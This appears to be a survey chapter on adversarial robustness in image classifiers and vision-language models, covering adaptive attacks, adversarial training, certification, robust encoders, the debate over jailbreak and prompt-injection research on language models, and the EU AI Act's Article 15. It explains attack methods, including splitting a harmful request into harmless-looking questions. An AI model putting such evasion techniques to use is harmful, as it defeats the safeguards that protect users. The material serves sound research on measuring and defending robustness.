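RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, includes a network whose lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy almost meet. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, its designers proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and attacks reduced the measured value to 32.64%. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For more accurate networks, the bounds are usually far apart or nobody has proved a lower bound, so the measured robustness depends on the quality of the attack.

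### Hidden gradients

Most strong attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless without fixing the network's errors. Suppose a designer rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network receives it. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But 0.549 rounds to 0.5 and 0.551 rounds to 0.6, so changing a pixel by 0.002 can still change the network's input by 0.1.

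An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it. They keep the rounding when they compute the network's answer, but compute the gradient as if the rounding step had returned its input unchanged. Other defences change the picture at random, for example by resizing it, which makes any single gradient unreliable. The attacker can instead average the gradient over many of these random changes. An attack designed to get past a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

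*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Athalye and others broke seven defences from a single conference in 2018, which showed how common the problem was. Schwinn and colleagues write that a few principles, including the two techniques above, were enough to break most defences of the period.

Testers can often detect hidden gradients by checking whether a stronger attacker appears to do worse than a weaker one. An attacker with a larger budget, more computing time or access to the weights can do everything that a weaker attacker can, so their success rate should not be lower. An unlimited budget should defeat any image classifier, because the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. If the attack still fails, its search method is faulty. The attack on Phi-3.5-Vision that succeeded less often with a budget of 0.20 than with 0.05 failed this kind of check.

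Hidden gradients are still a problem. Some recent defences clean each picture with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. Talluri cites a 2025 study by Kassis and others in which the robustness of these defences collapsed once the attack computed the gradient through the cleaning steps correctly and sampled enough random draws. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies did not prevent the collapse.

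### AutoAttack and what it misses

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill, and people who test their own defence may stop too early. AutoAttack instead runs the same four attacks on every model, with nothing to tune. Redgrave and Czajka list them:

- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent with the cross-entropy loss and an automatically adjusted step size.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a loss based on the gaps between the label scores. It can still find a direction when the network is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient has almost vanished.
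- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack alters randomly chosen square areas and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so hiding them does not stop it.

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it. Talluri reports that when AutoAttack's designers retested more than 50 defended models, they measured lower robust accuracy than published for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

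RobustBench ranks models mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation each time they classify an image, because adaptive attacks have often broken such defences (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*). AutoAttack still sometimes overestimates the robustness of the remaining models, so RobustBench also records the lowest robust accuracy measured under any attack.

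In three cases on CIFAR-10, designers added a component to an already robust network. In one case, this was a "neural ODE block", a layer that treats computation as a process unfolding over time. The other two used a component described in *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small variations around the average of a network's internal values.

| Addition | Original network | With the addition, under AutoAttack | With the addition, under the best known attack |
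|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Under AutoAttack, each of the three additions seemed to help. But the neural ODE network did much worse against perturbations computed on the original network. For MeanSparse, the attackers replaced the added operation with a smoother approximation when they computed the gradient. All three networks then scored below the ones they were built on. This removes the evidence that the additions help, but it doesn't prove that they do harm, because the original networks may not have faced equally determined attacks.

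Another network, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, had a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack. One further run of APGD-CE and thirty of Square Attack reduced it to 7.40%. Most of those runs used no gradients, so the drop suggests that the network's gradients had been misleading.

### Adversarial training

The most robust networks on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures that an attack has altered to fool it. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as a problem with two opposing parts:

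minimise over θ the sum, over all training pictures, of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The inner part looks for the most harmful perturbation of each picture, and the outer part looks for weights that keep the loss low even then. The training program alternates between them:

1. It takes a batch of labelled training pictures.
2. It runs projected gradient descent on each picture against the network's current weights. Huang and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10.
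3. It computes the gradient of the loss on the altered pictures with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss.
4. It moves on to the next batch and searches again, because perturbations that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about eleven backpropagation passes per update instead of one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies these repeated attack steps as the reason it is hard to scale up. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²² arithmetic operations in hundreds of training runs, all on images 32 pixels wide. They estimate that matching human robustness with current methods would take an impractical amount of computation.

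Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. Huang and colleagues describe "robust overfitting", in which a network becomes less robust on test pictures as training continues, even though its training loss keeps falling and its accuracy on unaltered pictures stays steady. The most effective remedy so far is to train on pictures made by a diffusion model. The leading network for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench used 300 million synthetic pictures in addition to the dataset's 50,000 training photographs.

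The network from Bartoldson's 2024 study has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, compared with 44.04% for the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary network on the same list scores 0.0%. Bartoldson's network still ranked first in April 2026. Some of its remaining errors occur on pictures that no longer match their labels.

Robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even with half the perturbation budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest ImageNet score on RobustBench is 62.12% at 4/255, from a network that scores 78.80% on unaltered photographs. This network also uses MeanSparse, and its robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack. Adaptive attacks lowered both of MeanSparse's CIFAR-10 scores, so they might well lower this one too.

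Huang and colleagues added a second training signal to the usual training method, pushing the classifier's internal vectors for an attacked picture towards those a diffusion model computes from a noisy copy of the clean picture. This improved accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

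Robust networks tend to make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. Bunzel argues that papers on defences obscure this loss of accuracy by comparing robust networks only with one another. He compared each of 186 robust models from RobustBench with the best ordinary models available and with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

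| Test | Robust models | Average accuracy on unaltered pictures | Behind an ordinary model of similar design | Behind the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

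The gap to the best ordinary model also reflects differences in design, so the comparison with similar designs better indicates how much ordinary accuracy is lost through adversarial training. It is still approximate. For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version and used a related design instead. Some of the robust networks were also trained on millions of extra images, which probably raised their ordinary accuracy and made the loss look smaller.

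Even for the leading CIFAR-10 network, the measured loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures depends heavily on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The robust network's accuracy is 93.68%, close to the 94.78% of the ordinary network on RobustBench. But the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.50%, so the robust network makes more than twelve times as many mistakes as that model. An attacker can exploit these mistakes by submitting ordinary pictures until one is misclassified.

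### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and others established in 2019, gives a guarantee that does not depend on how good an attack is. The classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

The size of the guarantee follows from the formula for a flat border that Ford and colleagues used. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier labels a share p of all noisy copies "cat", where p is more than one half. With a flat border, moving the picture straight to it would put half of the noisy copies on each side and tie the vote. No other shape of border allows a smaller change to do this, so the answer stays "cat" for every change with an ℓ2 size below

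R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, suppose σ is 0.25 and the votes give 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.977. Since Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, no change with an ℓ2 size below 0.5 can alter the answer. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget, gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74, which this certificate does not cover. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers changes only up to about 2.3/255.

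A larger guarantee requires either more noise, which makes the picture harder to classify, or more votes. Even if all of 1,000 noisy copies are labelled "cat", the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.62. With 100,000 unanimous votes, which take a hundred times as much computing, the radius is about 0.95, or roughly 50% larger.

The certificate shows that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct. It applies to the vote rather than to the underlying network, and it does not cover changes that are large in the ℓ2 norm but do not affect what people recognise, such as a shift by one pixel.

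Other certificates rely on software that analyses the network itself, but Schwinn and colleagues point out that most of these methods do not scale to large datasets. The software can also be wrong, and Talluri cites a test that found bugs in three established verification programs. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often have lower robust accuracy than adversarial training when tested with attacks.

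### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training gives limited protection against changes not included in the training. Gilmer and colleagues reduced a robust digit classifier's accuracy to 0% by altering only the background, and a CIFAR-10 network trained against small perturbations did worse than an ordinary one on images with most of their contrast removed.

The design of a network affects how well its robustness extends to types of perturbation not used in training. Singh, Croce and Hein trained ImageNet networks to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, then tested them on ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations. Networks were more robust to these if their first stage passed the image through a series of small overlapping filters instead of dividing it directly into patches.

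Talluri describes a larger comparison by Dai and others, who tested 16 models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, where a model fails on a picture if any one of the attacks succeeds, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average robustness had improved. This standard is harsh, but an attacker who can choose among the nine types needs only one to work.

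### Robust image encoders

Training a vision-language model from scratch on adversarial examples would take an enormous amount of compute. Since the language model receives image information only through the image encoder, researchers usually fine-tune the encoder alone and put it back into the model.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, compared several ways of doing this with CLIP's encoder. (This is not the Wang team that attacked GPT-5.4.) An early method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match each attacked picture with the text of its class label. FARE, the method behind Robust CLIP, needs no labels. If F is the original encoder and F_θ the one in training, FARE solves

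minimise over θ the average, over training pictures, of [ the maximum of ‖F_θ(x + δ) − F(x)‖² over all δ within the budget ].

The new encoder learns to give an attacked picture nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean version. Because the new embeddings stay close to the original ones, the language model can use them without retraining.

Wang and colleagues added captions to this objective in a method they call DAFT, which also trains the encoder to place an attacked picture closer to its own caption than to the most similar caption of another picture. When they used the least similar caption instead, robust accuracy at 2/255 fell from 38.9% to 0.2%, presumably because the task had become too easy for the encoder to learn anything from it.

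All the encoders were trained on COCO photographs with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives their average accuracy on 11 classification datasets. It also gives average accuracy on four sets of questions about pictures when the encoders are used in LLaVA, an open vision-language model.

| Encoder | Classification, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Questions, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
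| Original CLIP | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 40.4% | 26.9% | 16.5% | 43.0% | 26.1% | 21.3% |
| FARE | 58.3% | 37.7% | 21.6% | 48.1% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| DAFT | 57.4% | 38.9% | 23.0% | 47.5% | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Replacing the encoder clearly helps under attack, but it makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. With FARE, LLaVA's accuracy on questions that require reading text in clean pictures fell from 45.3% to 26.4%. DAFT's advantage over FARE is only one or two points. The largest budget tested was 4/255, a quarter of the 16/255 used in the attacks on commercial models.

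At least one of the results suggests a weak attack. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, FARE's measured robust accuracy was 3.7% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 but 6.8% at 4/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the attack at 4/255 must have missed some errors, unless the two tests used different samples of images.

An image encoder trained to resist altered pictures may leave the system vulnerable to altered text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with those of sentences such as "This is a photo of a dog". In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) attacked the pictures, the sentences or both. After TeCoA training on ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy was 41.47% when the pictures were attacked but 15.84% when the sentences were, only slightly above the original CLIP's 13.65%. Training on altered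 pictures and altered sentences together raised these scores to 46.58% and 41.34%. However, the text attack mostly replaced the class names, so some of the new sentences may no longer have described the right class.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that methods like FARE limit robustness by keeping the new embeddings close to CLIP's. They instead took encoders adversarially trained on huge collections of captioned images and trained the rest of LLaVA to work with them. Compared with swapping in an encoder, this raised average question-answering accuracy under strong attacks by 11.7% and caption scores by 28 points on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. For comparison, the original LLaVA scores about 122 on clean COCO images.

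Malik and colleagues chose the encoders by learning a linear conversion from each encoder's vectors to CLIP's, then testing whether the converted vectors could still be classified correctly under attack. Encoders adversarially trained on captioned pictures did well, while those trained only to classify ImageNet photographs did much worse. The encoder apparently needs to learn robust features that also correspond to language.

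Adversarial training of the whole vision-language model helped only if its encoder was already robust, in which case question-answering accuracy under attack rose by another 4.3%. With an ordinary encoder, the same training lowered scores on both clean and attacked images.

Malik and colleagues also applied strong random transformations to each picture before passing it to an ordinary model. This raised the model's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The attacker had the model's weights but did not know about the transformations. An attacker who did know could average the gradient over them, the technique that broke many earlier random defences, so the result is weak evidence of protection against an adaptive attack.

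### The dispute over progress with language models

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a decade of research failed to solve even the "toy" problem of small perturbations, and that with language models the field has moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Its argument is based mostly on attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injections.

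In an image test, an attack succeeds if the model gives the wrong label, and the attacker may only change the image within a set limit, such as 8/255 per pixel. Without the limit, the attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct label. Jailbreak tests have no such limit, because a harmful answer is unwanted whatever the user typed. They also lack a formal definition of "harmful".

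Without a precise goal or limit, designers cannot prove that a defence works, so they train models on known attacks or add filters. Attackers also struggle to find the worst case automatically, because text does not change in small steps. Rando and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people found better attacks by hand than programs did. Schwinn and colleagues point out that the weakness of automated attacks undermines the check with an unlimited budget, because these attacks may fail on language models even when they can submit any text. Such a failure shows that the attacks are weak rather than that the models are robust.

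Robustness is harder to measure for language models because another language model usually has to judge the answers. Some judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly by blocking the answers that the judge would have marked as harmful. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test.

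The argument about definitions applies less to perception, because whether a picture shows a tank or an ambulance does not depend on anyone's policy. The evaluation problems remain, though. Tests on commercial vision-language models also rely on a judge, and the success rates depend heavily on the judge's pass mark. Testers cannot access the weights, so they cannot run the white-box attacks that exposed weak defences in image classifiers.

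Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their position. One is that researchers have chosen harder problems because they are finally studying realistic attackers instead of artificial ones, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked. Another is that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than resisting adversarial examples, because a chatbot should never give instructions for explosives, whereas a classifier must output "guacamole" for images of guacamole but not for images of cats. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is still hard to establish what the model will never reveal.

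Some companies surround the model with filters and keep the details secret, which may reduce harm enough in practice. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but object that the secrecy prevents rigorous tests. Schwinn and colleagues independently identified similar problems. To address them, they want researchers to test one type of harm at a time, on open models and with shared leaderboards.

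Rando and colleagues say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved, though they allow that newer models may resist typical attacks better. The most direct objection is that newer models are harder to attack. The evidence Rando and colleagues cite for this view includes a 2025 OpenAI study of longer reasoning as a defence. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, reasoning made no clear difference against misleading pictures.

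## Where functional and security tests give different verdicts

A model can pass a functional test but fail a security test, and it can also fail a functional test in ways that are no use to an attacker. The table compares the two kinds of test.

| | Functional test | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input? | the tester, from inputs the system ought to handle | the attacker, within the limits of the threat model |
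| What does the result measure? | usually an average over many inputs | the worst outcome the attacker can bring about |
| What counts as a pass? | enough right answers for the intended use | the attacker does not reach the goal, or finds it too expensive |
| Does the change have to be invisible? | no, as long as the tester knows the correct answer | only if somebody who noticed it could stop the attack |
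| Do safeguards outside the model count? | only if the test covers the whole system | yes |
| How long does the result stay valid? | until the system, its task or its ordinary inputs change | until then, or until somebody finds a better attack |

The owner of a system can often tell when a functional test result is out of date, for example because a new camera produces darker pictures. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check for this, called drift detection. But a security test result can go out of date even when the system and its ordinary inputs haven't changed.

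### Choosing between two models

Suppose a company has to choose between two image classifiers. Model A labels 95% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 5% of attacked ones. Model B has had adversarial training and gets 87% of ordinary pictures and 60% of attacked ones right. A is better on ordinary pictures and B is better under attack, so the choice depends on how many pictures attackers have altered. If that share is q, the overall accuracies are

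A: 0.95(1 − q) + 0.05q = 0.95 − 0.90q

B: 0.87(1 − q) + 0.60q = 0.87 − 0.27q.

B is better when

0.87 − 0.27q > 0.95 − 0.90q, so 0.63q > 0.08, and therefore q > 0.08/0.63 ≈ 0.127.

By this measure, the company should choose B only if attackers have altered more than about 12.7% of the pictures. In general, if a defence lowers ordinary accuracy by *a* percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by *g* points, the break-even share of altered pictures is *a*/(*a* + *g*), which here is 8/(8 + 55).

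Ian Goodfellow recommends weighing the two accuracies according to how the model will be used. In his separate passage in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, he writes that it is usually too optimistic to assume an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume one always is.

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried to defend ImageNet classifiers against perturbations of up to 16/255. They used adversarial training with an added penalty for any difference between the network's scores for a clean picture and its attacked version. Under a white-box attack of up to ten steps, their network labelled 27.9% of pictures correctly, compared with 0.7% for an undefended one. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures dipped to 72%.

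Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a graph from this work in which the break-even share is 7.1%. Given the gain of 27.2 points under attack, the defence must have lost about two points of ordinary accuracy. The break-even share is lower than in the made-up example because the loss in ordinary accuracy is much smaller, even though the gain under attack is also smaller.

The graph also includes a network with ordinary adversarial training, which got 3.9% of attacked pictures right. It was more accurate than the new defence on ordinary pictures and more robust than the undefended network, but it never had the highest overall accuracy. Each network's overall accuracy is a straight line in q, so this network could be best somewhere only if it beat the other two where their lines cross, at q = 7.1%. Its accuracy under attack was only 3.2 points higher than the undefended network's, so it would have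 had to lose less than a quarter of a point to that network on ordinary pictures.

A break-even share is only as reliable as the attack used to calculate it. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the networks that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing the attack from its default of 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, the attack produced the targeted wrong label 98.6% of the time, and the defended network classified only 0.6% of pictures correctly. The defence had apparently made the loss bumpier around each picture, which slowed the search for errors without removing them.

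The undefended network scored roughly zero under the same attack, so the defence gained at most 0.6 points. If the defence still lowered ordinary accuracy by two points, the break-even share rises from 7.1% to about 78% or more. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released networks but told Engstrom and colleagues that their own figures came from different, unreleased networks. They had also warned in their paper that later attacks might succeed.

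### Costs and reactions

The calculation counts every error equally. Gilmer and colleagues point out that losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting one piece of spam through. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos if that is necessary to keep harmful ones out.

Suppose an error on an attacked picture costs k times as much as an error on an ordinary one. B makes 8 more errors than A on every 100 ordinary pictures and 55 fewer on every 100 attacked ones, so B is cheaper when

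0.55 · k · q > 0.08 · (1 − q).

With k = 1, this again gives 12.7%. If an error under attack costs ten times as much, perhaps because it lets an intruder into a building, the break-even share drops to 1.4%. If it costs a tenth as much, the share rises to 59%. A company that does not know these costs therefore learns little from the accuracies.

The calculation also treats q as fixed, although attackers may react to the company's choice. Suppose they alter 10% of the pictures if the company uses A but only 2% if it uses B, because most of their attempts fail against B. A would then be right on 86.0% of all pictures and B on 86.5%, so B would be right more often even though both shares of altered pictures are below 12.7%.

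Other reactions by the attacker favour A. B withstands the attack on 60% of pictures, but an attacker who can try different pictures has a 92% chance of at least one success in five attempts, if the attempts are independent. In the test set attack, an attacker using unaltered pictures needs 14 of them for a slightly better than even chance of at least one success against A, but only five against B.

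### Passing one test and failing the other

A very low error rate in ordinary use does not rule out a successful attack. Gilmer and colleagues cite another study led by Gilmer, which used artificial high-dimensional data and showed that a search could reliably find errors in a model that got fewer than one in a hundred million random samples wrong. A functional test of a hundred million samples would find less than one error on average. The model is good enough if nobody has a reason to search for its errors, but an attacker who can compute its gradient would find one.

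A classifier can also fail under attack without helping the attacker. Some researchers had suggested that drivers might alter their licence plates so that traffic cameras misread them. Gilmer and colleagues reply that people can review the photographs, and that anyone who receives a ticket by mistake can challenge it in court. A misread plate would only guarantee that a person looks at the photograph. A driver would do better with something that also stops a person from reading the plate in the photograph, such as a retractable cover, fake mud or a clear spray meant to overexpose it.

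The camera system passes this security test because of the reviewers, so the result holds only if they have time to look. The classifier still has a functional problem, since every plate it misreads takes some of their time, whether an attacker or real mud caused the error.

Gilmer and colleagues note that an imperfect malware detector may still help if it relies on features that are expensive for attackers to change. Attacks on it could succeed often in a laboratory, where changing a feature costs nothing, but much less often when criminals have to pay for each change.

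The hardest cases involve defences that make ordinary performance worse. Gilmer and colleagues consider a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations but misses more unaltered signs, and find it hard to see why anyone would want it. A self-driving car must already handle places where a stop sign is missing, and it will encounter unaltered signs far more often than perturbed ones. The argument is weaker for a system with no backup, such as a filter that blocks illegal images and whose decisions no person reviews.

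A defence can also fail a security test and still be useful. Adversarial logit pairing broke down under a longer attack, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it made labels steadier, so it might still suit a video camera.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in fields such as health care, education, employment and law enforcement. Its article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separates functional failures from security failures.

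Paragraph 4, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake").

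In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude that paragraph 4 covers unintentional causes and paragraph 5 deliberate ones. The same wrong answer can therefore fall under either paragraph. For example, a system that misreads a sign has a robustness problem if the cause is frost on the lens, but a cybersecurity problem if someone put stickers on the sign to cause the mistake.

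Nolte and colleagues point out that paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible, while paragraph 5 simply requires resilience. Paragraph 5, which concerns attacks, is therefore stricter if taken literally, although nobody has a complete defence against attacks. It also requires the measures to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so it can hardly require a system that nobody can fool. Nolte and colleagues criticise such terms as vague.

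They also distinguish systems from models. The duties apply to systems, which may include human reviewers, filters and backups, while the description of adversarial examples refers to mistakes by the model. Most published measurements of robustness are also of models. A robust accuracy of 5% would therefore not by itself show that the licence-plate system breaks the rules, nor would 70% show that another system complies.

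The division by intention works less well for a tester's own adversarial examples. A tester who runs projected gradient descent to look for weaknesses designs an input to cause a mistake, as paragraph 5 describes, but no unauthorised third party is involved. The result could be evidence under both paragraphs, because it shows that an attack is possible and may also show that the model is close to failing in ordinary noise.

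Which paragraph applies can affect how a provider proves compliance. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes Recital 77 of the AI Act in its list of guiding questions. Under that recital, providers whose products also fall under the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products may meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the essential requirements of those rules. They must still meet the Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness.

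### Different filing systems

Other documents separate functional and security concerns differently. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* groups adversarial attacks with data drift and component failures under technical robustness. Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, list the duties in paragraphs 4 and 5 separately, but use "robustness" to mean stability in performance, safety and security.

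*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is an assessment catalogue written at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, for developers and auditors. It covers robustness in the chapter on reliability and has a separate chapter on safety and security. One of its opening examples is an autonomous vehicle that fails to detect pedestrians because of noise in the image, which can occur without anyone adding it. From this point of view, an adversarial example is a sign of a weak model, and an auditor would want to know about it even if nobody were trying to attack the system.

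The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks and sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An auditor who used only this taxonomy might miss a weakness that noise or compression might trigger but no plausible attacker could exploit. Looking only at reliability, however, might lead the auditor to overlook an attacker who can cause the same rare failure a thousand times by resending one input.

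### Robustness to what?

Tamponi and colleagues object that the Act does not define robustness precisely or set any measure or threshold for it. They argue that the word means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which changes. A self-driving car needs protection against adversarial examples, but an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus will spread may not.

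Even similar tasks can call for very different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One subjected networks that detect kidney cancer in tissue samples to six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a network to detect tuberculosis using chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both used the same statistic to measure how well a network separated healthy from diseased cases before and after the change. But the first study measured resistance to an attacker, while the second measured whether the network worked on new patients, so neither result could substitute for the other.

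The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The three bodies are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which specialises in telecommunications. If a provider follows the standards, its system is legally presumed to comply. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is drafting the standards for the AI Act.

In late 2025, according to Tamponi and colleagues, the only international standard on robustness that the European bodies had adopted was the first part of ISO/IEC 24029. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no real system could do. It also gives an overview of three ways to assess neural networks:

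- statistical methods, which measure how far performance drops from a reference level
- formal methods, which prove a result under restrictive assumptions
- empirical methods, which rely on experiments and expert judgement

A second part covers formal methods in more detail, but the European bodies had not adopted it. A third part is planned on adversarial robustness and changes in the data. The series deals only with neural networks, and Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the third part can give enough guidance for every use. They propose general standards, more specific ones for each field, and a shared collection of tests that providers can update.

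The AI Act standards were originally due on 30 April 2025. By late 2025 the committee expected to finish in early 2026, but it missed that date too. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) reported that the committee still needed time to publish them.

Lawmakers have postponed the Article 15 duties. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. Until those dates, Article 15 does not require providers to protect these systems against adversarial examples.

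More precise standards could create a different problem. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the Act implicitly assumes that some metric can accurately measure each requirement and that changing a system to meet the metric will not harm its overall performance. Most defences against small perturbations contradict the second assumption because they lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

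Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 research papers that measured some additional property, such as fairness or robustness, alongside performance on the main task. In 62 of them the researchers also tried to improve the property, but only 48 papers examined how this affected other measures. Fifty-nine papers contained no advice on how developers should use the extra measurements.

Article 15 offers some protection against choosing a model for robustness alone, because it also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions for use. A company that replaced model A with model B would have to tell its customers that accuracy had fallen from 95% to 87%. But the article does not specify how much accuracy a provider may give up for better resistance to attack. A fixed threshold for robustness could not determine this either, because the right balance depends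 on how often attacks occur and how much harm each kind of error does.

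## What adversarial examples show about the features models use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial changes imitate real patterns in the photographs that help predict the label but that people do not notice. Earlier explanations mostly treated adversarial examples as flaws in the model. On the linear account, for example, thousands of tiny pixel changes add up because a network responds to each of them in proportion.

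Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any number computed from an image. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f that averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if y·f(x + δ) is still positive on average when an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ for each image x. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training selects only for correct answers, so it does not favor pointed ears over a faint pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

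A made-up example shows how this leads to fragile classifiers. Suppose a program takes two independent, normally distributed measurements of each picture. The first averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, but its standard deviation is 0.05. On its own, the first measurement gives the right answer 84.1% of the time and the second 97.7%. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, so it computes

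s = 1·x₁ + 40·x₂

and answers "cat" if s is positive. It is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each measurement by 0.2 reduces this to about 8%, because that is enough to turn a typical cat's second measurement from 0.1 to −0.1. A classifier that used only the first measurement would drop from 84.1% to 78.8%. It would be far more robust, but it would also make many more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

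### Learning from wrong labels

Real photographs do not come with a list of their features, so Ilyas and colleagues needed an indirect test. It has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph, and add a small perturbation that makes the network answer with that class.
3. Label the perturbed photograph with the target class. A picture that people still see as a cat may now have the label "deer".
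4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels only.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

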